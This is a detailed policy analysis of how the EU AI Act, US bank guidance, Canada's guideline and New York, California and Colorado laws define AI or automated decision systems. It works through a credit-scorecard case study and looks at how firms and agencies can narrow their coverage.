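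The last group is "simple prediction systems". The Commission excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Most of the systems it gives as examples predict an average. One uses last week's mean temperature to forecast tomorrow's, and another uses past waiting times to estimate how long a customer will wait for support.

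ICCL called performance an "excuse", and a literal reading of the exclusion does produce strange results. A city might buy a neural network to predict which families will need emergency housing. If the network predicts no better than a simple average, the city could argue that the Act does not apply, while a more accurate network would still be covered. The exclusion would then exempt some systems because they work badly, although a bad prediction can do more harm than a good one when officials rely on it. The city would also have to calculate the simple average and compare the network with it before it knew whether it had an AI system under the Act.

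The Commission probably meant that the method is simple, not that its results are poor. If so, the exclusion resembles the word "complex" in the 2026 American bank guidance and has the same weakness, because simple methods can be used to make important decisions. CEPS also recommended a complexity threshold, but suggested considering a system's potential effects on society as well as its technical characteristics.

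### Most AI systems have no duties

The European Commission ends its guidelines by stating that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act. For example, a company whose AI system predicts demand for umbrellas normally doesn't have to file anything or notify anyone. The Act bans some AI practices, sets rules for high-risk systems, and requires transparency from some other systems, such as chatbots. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and these rules depend partly on how much compute was used to train the model.

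This makes a broad definition much less burdensome than under the American bank guidance of 2011 or Canada's new guideline, which both require some paperwork for every model. Under the EU Act, the main burden of a broad definition is the time a firm spends finding out which of its systems are subject to duties.

The Commission's statement has one exception, Article 4, which concerns "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI sensibly. It applies to every provider and deployer of an AI system, whatever the risk, including a firm whose only system is harmless. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, its legislators acknowledged that this duty was an additional burden, particularly for smaller firms.

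Complying with the Act costs little outside high-risk uses, which helps explain why the financial industry cared so much about regression. It hardly matters whether a regression that forecasts the number of visitors to a bank's website counts as AI. But assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the definition determines whether a lender's regression faces the full set of requirements or none. Including simple methods therefore raises compliance costs almost entirely for the minority of tools that firms use for sensitive decisions, where the case for checking them is also strongest.

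### What compliance may cost

Published estimates give only a rough idea of that cost. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian's *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites figures of up to €400,000 to bring some AI systems and models into compliance, and up to 17% in added development costs for affected projects. Both are upper limits taken from other work, and the paper does not give the assumptions behind them, such as how large the firms were or whether they already had the documentation and quality controls that the Act requires. A bank that has validated its models for years would presumably pay less than a start-up that has never written a test plan.

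The two figures also amount to very different burdens. An extra 17% comes to €400,000 only for a project that costs about €2.35 million. For a simple regression that cost €50,000 to develop, it would be €8,500. Neither figure is the average cost of compliance, and neither should be multiplied by the number of AI systems in Europe, since most of them don't have to meet such requirements.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to reduce its duties and an even stronger one not to break the law while doing so. The paper by Yew and colleagues is about conduct that satisfies both motives by keeping to the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They sort it into three categories:

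- Scope: a firm arranges its product or business so that the Act does not apply at all.
- Exemptions: a firm fits its work into an exception, such as the one for scientific research.
- Categories: a firm accepts that the Act applies but places its system, or its own role, in a class with lighter duties.

Relabelling a system as ordinary software belongs to the first category. A better definition can do little about the other two, which depend on exceptions and tiers. The paper acknowledges that such conduct is still little documented under the Act because the law is new, and it relies partly on precedents from other fields. Its taxonomy identifies ways firms could avoid the Act but doesn't measure how many do so.

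### How practitioners classify their own systems

Firms can also get the answer wrong by accident. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (*Self-Service or Not?*, 2025) built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's scope and risk categories. They tested it on 78 employees of one company with over 100,000 staff. Eleven each classified a real AI project while researchers watched over a shared screen. The projects included an assistant that highlights clauses in legal documents and a system that looks for fights in video from train carriages. The other 67 used the questionnaire alone while the software recorded their clicks.

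The participants whom the researchers observed often struggled to decide whether their system met the definition of an AI system. They also struggled with "safety component", a term that helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Some misclassified their system because they considered how a person might misuse it when the question was about its intended purpose. In the larger group, 21 of the 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them mentioned the question about other EU product laws.

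Schnitzer and colleagues report "several cases" of misclassification but no error rate, so the study cannot show how often firms misjudge their systems or whether the mistakes tend to reduce their duties. It also does not test the hardest part of the definition, because the eleven observed participants brought projects that their company already regarded as AI, not spreadsheets or regressions. The questionnaire also reduced the definition's seven elements to a single question about output, autonomy and whether the system infers its responses "rather than following only fixed rules".

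Schnitzer and colleagues finished collecting data before the Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025. The guidelines may have helped with some cases since then, but they note that the Commission excludes systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and does not define that phrase. Participants in the study opened worked examples more than any other kind of help, so a catalogue of classified systems might help firms more than another explanation of "inference".

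### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which left Article 3(1) unchanged. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and reduced the Act's burden by changing its tiers and timetable.

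The change closest to a scope definition concerns the term "safety component", which had confused Schnitzer's participants. The legislators thought the old wording could classify too many systems as high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify.

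The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so a manufacturer could have avoided the safety-component classification by describing the software that steers its warehouse robots as a tool for saving time. The legislators mostly prevented this by adding that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. If a fault could send a robot into a worker, the software counts however the manufacturer describes it. The new provisions apply from August 2, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

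The Omnibus also weakened the literacy duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This reduces the burden of being covered for every firm with an AI system, including those that had no other duties.

The high-risk requirements will apply later than planned, from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's summary. Until then, a lender avoids few duties by keeping its regression outside the definition, so evidence of relabelling may remain scarce.

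*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex for products regulated mainly under their own laws, to avoid overlaps between the Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The software in a factory robot can still be an AI system under Article 3(1), but the robot's manufacturer will find most of its duties in machinery law.

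## Is a credit scorecard AI? One tool under five definitions

A credit scorecard is a table of points that a lender adds up to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Lenders typically build scorecards with logistic regression, the method that caused the most argument over the EU's definition of AI. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two scorecards from the same data to see whether either one "infers" in the EU's sense.

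### How a lender builds a scorecard

Poretschkin and Naeven used public records on 150,000 borrowers. The records gave ten facts about each borrower and showed whether they had defaulted, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers left out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons and kept 30% of the records for testing.

The builder first sorts each variable into bands. For each band, the builder compares the share of all borrowers who repaid that falls into it with the share of all defaulters that does. In one of the researchers' trial tables, 13.3% of the borrowers who repaid and 18.6% of those who defaulted had monthly incomes between 2,692 and 4,000. The natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(13.3/18.6) = −0.34, is the band's "weight of evidence". A negative value means people in the band default more often than average.

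The builder then fits a logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight:

log-odds of repayment = constant + (weight 1 × evidence 1) + (weight 2 × evidence 2) + …

Finally, the builder turns the results into points. Poretschkin and Naeven chose a scale on which 20 extra points double the odds of repayment, so they multiplied each term by 20/ln 2, or about 28.9. In one of their scorecards, a single late payment has a weight of evidence of −0.882. The published points imply a regression weight of about 0.51, and the late payment's score is −0.882 × 0.51 × 28.9, or about −13 points.

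They print this extract for two of the variables:

| Variable | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Missing | 2 |
| | Up to 3,000 | −4 |
| | Over 3,000, up to 5,000 | −3 |
| | Over 5,000, up to 7,000 | 0 |
| | Over 7,000, under 10,000 | 3 |
| | 10,000 or more | 5 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | None | 8 |
| | One | −13 |
| | Two or more | −29 |

An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late once gets −3 and −13 points, a total of −16. An applicant who earns 8,000 and has never paid late gets 3 and 8, a total of 11. If they are otherwise equal, the 27-point gap means the second applicant's odds of repaying are about 2.5 times as good (2^(27/20)). A lender would add the points for the other variables and compare the total with a cut-off.

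### Five levels of inference

A clerk could add up these points on paper, so if a scorecard infers anything in the EU's sense, it does so mainly while the lender is building it. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore grade a system by how much the data determined during its construction:

- Level 0, fixed mapping: people write every rule, and the data change nothing.
- Level 1, fitted parameters: people fix the form of the calculation and the data supply the numbers in it, as in a plain logistic regression.
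- Level 2, selection: the data also pick from options that people listed in advance, such as which variables to include.
- Level 3, construction: the data produce a structure that nobody listed in advance, such as the branches of a decision tree.
- Level 4, learned representations: the data also determine how the system describes its own inputs, as in neural networks and large language models.

The researchers place Level 0 outside the Act's definition and Levels 3 and 4 inside it. They leave Levels 1 and 2 open because the Act does not specify how much the data must determine. Their scale covers only systems built from data, so it does not help classify expert systems.

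### Two builds, almost the same scorecard

For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision tree set the bands by repeatedly choosing the split that best separated defaulters from everyone else. The researchers set limits, such as requiring each band to contain at least 5% of borrowers and, for most variables, requiring the risk to move in one direction from band to band. A program then added variables one at a time and stopped when the next one no longer improved accuracy by a set amount. The tree is at Level 3, the choice of variables at Level 2 and the regression at Level 1. The researchers grade a system by its highest-level part, so this scorecard is at Level 3.

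For the hand-built scorecard, they studied tables of default rates and set the bands themselves, dividing income at round numbers such as 3,000 and 5,000. They kept every variable whose predictive value passed a fixed threshold, then fitted the regression. This scorecard is at Level 1.

The two scorecards are hard to tell apart. Both use six variables, five of which they share, and the same bands for late payments. On the test data, the chance that a randomly chosen good borrower outscored a randomly chosen defaulter was 85.2% for the semi-automated scorecard and 85.0% for the hand-built one. On income and late payments, the first applicant above gets −16 from both scorecards. The second gets 12 from the semi-automated scorecard and 10 from the hand-built one.

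The grades differ because of what people did during development. An analyst who merges two of the tree's neighbouring bands keeps the rest of its structure, so the banding stays at Level 3. The grade falls if the analyst discards the tree's bands and draws new ones, because the data no longer determine the structure. This distinction fits the Act's exclusion of systems based on rules that only people defined. But the researchers who drew the bands by hand also followed the data, since they adjusted the edges to raise a measure of predictive value. A program could have applied their threshold for choosing variables just as well. An inspector could not grade the finished scorecards without the development records.

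### The five definitions

| Definition | Hand-built scorecard | Semi-automated scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Model | Model |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Depends on "complex" | Depends on "complex", but more likely a model |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Model | Model |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably an AI system |
| California's rule on automated decisions | Covered if it replaces human judgment | Covered if it replaces human judgment |

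The 2011 American definition is the easiest to apply. The scorecard meets it because a score is a quantitative estimate of the odds of repayment, and the lender used statistical techniques to produce it. How the lender chose the bands makes no difference.

Under the 2026 wording, a bank could argue that six sets of points are too simple to be a "complex" method, or that adding them up is excluded arithmetic. The second argument is weak because the points come from a statistical theory, and the exclusion for fixed rules does not fit for the same reason. The answer therefore depends on whether the scorecard is "complex", a word the guidance does not define. The finished scorecard is simple, but building it takes several stages, and an error at any of them affects every applicant. A cautious bank would probably list both scorecards as models, though another bank could defend leaving out the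 hand-built one.

Canada's definition would cover both scorecards, and even one whose points came entirely from experts' judgment. How a scorecard is built could affect its risk rating but not whether the guideline applies.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in matters such as lending. Whether a scorecard meets this definition depends on how the lender uses it. It does if the lender's software rejects everyone below the cut-off, but not if a loan officer understands the score, reviews the rest of the file and has the authority to decide otherwise. The rule may not apply to many lenders anyway, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers.

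### Where the EU authorities stand

In the EU, the hand-built scorecard is an AI system only if fitting parameters is enough to count as inference. The European Commission has been inconsistent on this. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had told member states it considered regression techniques to be AI. Two months later, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines on the definition. The published guidelines allowed both readings.

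Poretschkin and Naeven find a further problem with the passage on optimisation. Fitting a regression is mathematical optimisation because it minimises an error, but so is training any other machine-learning model. An exemption for optimisation therefore gives no reason to treat a regression differently from a neural network. They also note that the Council's compromise draft named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. The final Act does not mention it, and either side can cite the omission.

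In November 2025, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), an article in a European Central Bank newsletter, reported "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) proposed expressly excluding linear and logistic regressions used for credit scoring from high-risk AI, unless they were part of a more complex AI system that needed assessing as a whole. The semi-automated scorecard might fall under the exception for more complex systems, because its regression uses bands that a decision tree chose.

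In this debate, the views of the European Banking Authority, which drafts common standards for the EU's banks, come mostly from secondhand accounts. The *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), from the European Banking Federation and other lobby groups, claims that the authority supports the view that simple regressions under human supervision are not risky. Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025) reports that the authority wants case-by-case assessment of models that combine traditional statistics with machine learning.

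In April 2026 German banks and insurers feared that the Commission's AI Office was about to bring common statistical methods back into the definition. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) makes much the same case for excluding stand-alone regressions as the banks' lobby group AFME made in 2024. But it would count a regression as part of an AI system if other methods shape the decision, for example by transforming the variables in a data-driven way. A decision tree that sets income bands arguably does this, so the semi-automated scorecard could count as AI under the banks' test.

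Both groups stress that a regression does not adapt once it is in use, but this does not set regressions apart from other methods. Singh and colleagues held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, and none of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, did not settle whether a credit scorecard is AI. One of its examples of a high-risk system is "an AI system" that produces a numerical measure of creditworthiness from a person's payment behaviour and income, to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The extract above fits that description almost exactly, but the example covers only systems already classed as AI, so it does not help decide whether a scorecard is one. The draft's section on credit scoring does not mention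 regression.

### What a lender could gain from the simpler build

If regulators accept that Level 1 falls outside the definition, a European lender that bands its variables by hand would avoid all of the Act's high-risk requirements for its scorecard. In Poretschkin and Naeven's test, banding by hand lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on the measure above. At the upper estimate of 17% for added compliance costs, a lender that spends €200,000 on development would save €34,000, less the wages of the analysts who draw the bands. Many lenders already build scorecards by hand and would not have to change anything. A lender that switched from the semi-automated build to avoid the Act would change its scorecard's legal status but give borrowers nearly the same scores.

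Poretschkin and Naeven accept that an intermediate design, in which the tree may choose only one or two edges from a fixed list, would probably drop to Level 2. A lender could therefore keep most of the automation and still argue that its scorecard is in the uncertain part of the scale.

A scorecard that is clearly AI can still fall outside the high-risk tier, depending on its purpose. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that only sets interest rates is not high-risk, but one that also assesses creditworthiness is. The draft also excludes scoring used only for premium credit cards or travel loans, which it does not class as essential services. The provider would have to show the authorities that it intended the system only for such products.

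IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test their scoring for bias now, because retraining takes months and the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

### Would borrowers be safer?

The ECB argues that the Act's strict requirements are meant for systems whose workings are hard to see, unlike those of a regression. Banks already validate these models under financial law, so the ECB expects the extra duties to add cost without materially reducing risk.

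Some evidence suggests that simpler models treat borrowers more equally. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. With logistic regression, the approval rate for a disadvantaged group was 67% of the rate for other applicants, compared with 58% with a neural network. A rule that led lenders to choose regressions over neural networks could therefore reduce inequality, although the network was better at telling good borrowers from defaulters (79.2% against 73.4%, on the same measure as before).

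But 0.67 is still a large gap, and it appeared even though the points were traceable and the regression did not use sensitive attributes. Alcarva also found that reweighing, which changes how much each past case counts in training, raised the fraction to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. A lender has to test for the gap before it can correct it, and a lender outside the Act has one less reason to test.

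The comparison with neural networks is also little help in choosing between Poretschkin and Naeven's two versions of the scorecard, because both produce a table of points that a loan officer can read. The hand-built version gives the borrower almost no extra transparency and nearly the same score, but without the protection of the Act's checks.

Existing bank supervision replaces only part of that protection. In the same opinion, the ECB writes that prudential supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review the AI Act's requirements or pursue breaches of them. Their main concern is whether a bank is sound. A bank that wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one group because of its scorecard loses some business, but this rarely threatens its survival.

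The ECB's complaint about duplicated work is stronger, but legislators could address it without exempting regression. The Act already treats banks as complying with some of its provisions if they meet similar duties under financial law. Legislators could extend that approach to more of the validation that banks already do, while keeping the checks for discrimination.

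## Laws that cover a tool only when it replaces human judgment

Under California's privacy rules, a credit scorecard can fall outside the law if a loan officer properly reviews each file. Other American laws define their scope by how much of a decision people still make, whatever technique the tool uses. Some cover any tool that "assists" a human decision, some cover only a tool that "substantially assists" one, and the narrowest cover only a tool that "replaces" one. The reasoning behind the narrower wordings is that a tool is less dangerous when a person can catch its mistakes, so lawmakers can concentrate on tools that nobody checks.

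### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems. An employer that screens candidates with a covered tool must commission such an audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

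The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75 (30/40). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The main burdens on a covered employer are the cost of the audit and the risk of publishing an embarrassing ratio.

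City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. The employer must also use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law does not explain "substantially", so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined the phrase in a rule. A tool meets it only if the employer does one of three things:

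- relies on the output alone and considers no other factors;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a weighted total of a software score, an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the tool meets the second test. If all three have the same weight, the tool meets none of the tests, although its score still settles many close cases. An employer without fixed weights can avoid coverage even more easily, because a recruiter who has seen both the score and the résumé can say that the résumé mattered more.

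The rule covers a tool that rejects the bottom half of applicants before anyone reads their résumés, since the employer considers nothing else at that stage. But it also narrows the list of covered techniques by requiring that a computer choose at least some of the inputs or their weights. A points table that a manager wrote by hand is therefore outside the law, even if it rejects people automatically.

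### Missing audits

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required audits and notices. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, or use one and give the score no more weight than an interview. Outsiders cannot tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered and need not publish their reasons. Wright and colleagues called their finding "null compliance" because the absence of an audit proves neither compliance nor a violation.

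This is a serious defect in a law that depends on public disclosure. Job applicants cannot complain about a tool they have never heard of, and researchers cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If the law covered every employer that uses scoring software, an inspector could tell from a purchase contract whether it applied, which is much easier than finding out how much weight a recruiter gave a score.

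In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP had found one case of non-compliance in a review of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases that DCWP had missed.

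Part of the problem was therefore weak enforcement, which a better definition would not have fixed. But the 17 cases are only potential breaches, and the definition is one reason they are hard to confirm. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has committed to most of the audit's recommendations.

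### California's empty inventory

A 2023 state law requires the California Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy. The definition resembles New York's but is broader because it omits "substantially". It covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. It excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators, databases and a few other ordinary tools.

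The California Department of Technology's guidance made clear that a system can meet this definition even when a human makes the final decision. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, agencies should report a program that recommends whether to approve a benefit if state employees rely on the recommendation to decide. They should also report generative AI that ranks job applications for a recruiter.

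Even so, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 of 204 agencies replied for the first inventory and none listed a high-risk system. The report gives no reasons for the individual answers.

CalMatters (2025) soon named two systems that seemed to qualify. One was COMPAS, a program that the state's prison department used to score inmates, and the other was Thomson Reuters software that the Employment Development Department had used to score unemployment claims for fraud. Over the winter holidays of 2020, the employment department paused benefits on 1.1 million claims after the scoring, and a state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of them were legitimate. The department would not say whether it still used the software.

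Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies and that his department relied on them to report accurately. The guidance had likewise told agencies to ask their own lawyers if they had questions about the statute. Each agency therefore decided whether its own systems were high-risk, and one that decided they were not had nothing further to disclose.

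The empty list was also hard to reconcile with the legislature's cost estimates for a separate bill, which would have required agencies to assess algorithms that make "consequential decisions". In three analyses, legislative staff estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. Porat could not fully explain the difference, but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. The analysts may also have read their definition more broadly than the agencies read theirs.

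### Six systems a year later

The next inventory, published in June 2026, lists six systems in use, one in development, and one that a university campus had tried and dropped. The definition had not changed, and several of the systems were old. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The technology department attributed the higher count to a more thorough evaluation, in which it met with agencies and asked about their systems.

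This is unusually good evidence of how much a definition by itself affects coverage. Under the same definition, agencies reported no systems when they classified their own tools through an online form, and six when someone asked follow-up questions. The true number may be higher, because agencies still make the final determination. KPBS notes that the list leaves out several generative AI projects, including Poppy, an assistant that state employees use to draft documents and research policy. Poppy may fall outside the definition if it only drafts text, but an employee could also ask it whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit.

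The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) also explains why six agencies withdrew seven systems they had first reported. Most of the reasons are convincing. For example, the Department of Transportation's two systems inform traffic research and affect no identifiable person, and the California Science Center had switched off the relevant features of its cameras.

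Two of the explanations show how such definitions can cover fewer tools in practice. The transportation department wrote that one system's output did not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, but the word "substantially" is not in the statute. The extra word made no difference there because the system did not affect individuals. An agency that applied the same reading to a benefits tool, however, could wrongly leave it out of the inventory. The health care access department withdrew a funding portal from the inventory because it used no machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. If the portal applies fixed rules instead, a mistake in those rules could still deny somebody money, and the inventory would not list the portal.

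The six systems also illustrate the difference between laws that cover tools that "assist" human judgment and laws that cover only tools that "replace" it. The table describes people's role in each system, as the agencies reported it, and applies the narrower test from California's privacy rules. Those rules apply to businesses, not state agencies, so the last column shows only whether each system fits the wording of the test.

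| System | Human role | Would a "replace" test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, which helps plan prisoners' rehabilitation | Staff can override it and must not use the score alone | Probably not |
| California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts new felony arrests | The top score bars people from certain reentry programs | Probably |
| Parole violation and discharge tool | Agents can override it if they give reasons | Probably not |
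| Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in exams | Instructors use its ratings, and students can appeal | Depends on the instructor |
| Turnitin, which flags essays that AI may have written | Staff review flagged work before any discipline | Probably not |
| Unemployment fraud detection | Staff review all output | Probably not |

On this reading, a "replace" test would clearly cover only one of the six systems. That system gives prisoners a risk score from 1 to 5, and a 5 excludes them from two programs that let people serve the end of a sentence in the community. The prison department cannot change an automated score. Someone who thinks their score is wrong has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

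The other answers depend on the agencies' accounts of their own procedures, and it also matters whether people review a tool's output before or after it affects someone. The employment department reports that people review all of its fraud software's output, but in 2020 it paused 1.1 million claims over a holiday period, far too many for staff to have examined each one first. Reviewing a claim after it is paused does not prevent the claimant from going without money in the meantime.

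### The privacy rules before and after narrowing

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy act, proposed rules on businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology" in November 2024 and later narrowed their broad wording. Businesses that use such technology in covered ways must tell people beforehand, explain on request how it reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out.

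The draft covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The last condition would have applied when a business used the output as a key factor in a person's decision, such as when a manager relied mainly on a software score to choose whom to promote. Business groups objected. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued among other things that the draft rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions.

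In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", which it defined as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A clerk who approves every recommendation without analysing it fails the second condition, and one who needs a manager's permission to disagree fails the third.

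The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed its definition of artificial intelligence because the rules no longer used the term. One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI. The commenter was probably wrong, because a company gains nothing by renaming its technique when the definition depends on the role humans play in the decision.

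The agency's economists had estimated the draft's cost in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). They assumed that a software developer paid $91.14 an hour would work on compliance for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They estimated the total cost at $835 million in the first year, an average of three scenarios, and $125 million to $250 million a year after that. Dividing the first-year total by the midpoint of the per-business range implies that the draft covered about 30,500 businesses.

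The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that 5,233 businesses will have to comply with the final version, at a cost of $447.7 million over ten years. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the number of businesses subject to the privacy act as a whole at 52,326.

| | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Technology replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Technology decides without human involvement |
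| Businesses covered | About 30,500 (calculated) | 5,233 |
| Share of businesses under the act | About 58% | 10% |
| Cost over ten years | $2.0–3.1 billion (calculated) | $448 million |

The final estimate works out to about $85,600 per covered business over ten years. At that rate, 30,500 businesses would have paid about $2.6 billion, which is within the range for the draft. Nearly all of the saving therefore seems to come from covering fewer businesses rather than from making compliance cheaper for those still covered.

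These figures combine the effects of the human-involvement test and a narrower range of covered uses, and the agency did not publish separate estimates for the two changes. The draft had also covered some profiling of workers, students and people in public places, behavioural advertising, and the use of personal data to train certain systems. The final version covers only "significant decisions" about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and the agency dropped insurance and criminal justice from that list.

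The 10% is also a judgment, based on the agency's "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology rather than on a survey. The draft's figures were uncertain too, as its use of three scenarios suggests. The fall from 30,500 to 5,233 is a reasonable guide to the direction and rough size of the change, but 5,233 is less precise than it looks.

The estimates also leave out the benefits of the automated-decision rules, such as fairer treatment or a chance to correct a mistake, because Behnke and colleagues found no data with which to put a dollar value on them. The agency claims $282 billion in benefits for the whole package over ten years, but these come from fewer cybercrimes, which it attributes to other parts of the rules. Its accounts therefore include what businesses saved when it narrowed the definition, but not any loss to job applicants and borrowers.

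The rules took effect on January 1, 2026 (Francis and Gluck, 2025), but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. There is therefore no evidence yet on how many think they are covered.

### Colorado's "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI act used a test close to the one in California's abandoned draft. It covered AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. The threshold for a substantial factor was low, since a system's output only had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. A score that a recruiter weighed equally with an interview could meet this test, although it would fall outside New York City's rule. Having a recruiter read every file would not have exempted the tool. Businesses lobbied for changes before the act took effect, and in 2025 the legislature postponed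 its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

### The incentive to keep a person in the process

If a law covers only tools that decide alone, a business can avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Lawyers have pointed this out to their clients. According to an article in the National Law Review, an organisation can use the same technology without meeting California's definition, and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities", if humans are sufficiently involved. The law intends this if the reviewer really checks the decisions, but if the reviewer only confirms them, the change is just relabelling.

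The agency's own cost figures show when each is more likely. The middle estimate for first-year compliance is about $27,300 per business. Behnke and colleagues put the average wage of office staff at $25.91 an hour, so the same money would buy about 1,055 hours of review. That is enough for some 12,700 decisions at five minutes each, or about 63,000 at one minute each.

A small lender with 3,000 applications a year could therefore review each one carefully for much less than the first-year cost of compliance. A large employer with 50,000 applicants could do so only if its reviewers spent little more than a minute on each. In later years, compliance costs fall to 15% to 30% of the first year's, but reviewers' wages continue, so careful review saves money only for businesses that make fewer than about 2,000 to 4,000 decisions a year. The calculation leaves out overheads and the value of avoiding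 disclosure, but it suggests that businesses with the most applicants have the strongest reason to review them superficially.

Businesses that remain covered by California's rules can also choose between letting people opt out of an automated decision and letting them appeal it to a human reviewer with the authority to change the result. Because this review comes after the decision, it helps only people who know they can appeal and have time to do so.

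### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A hiring experiment gives reason to doubt that human review offers much protection. For the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. He attributes this to people examining cases less closely when they trust a tool. If he is right, human review may weaken as tools improve, and the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

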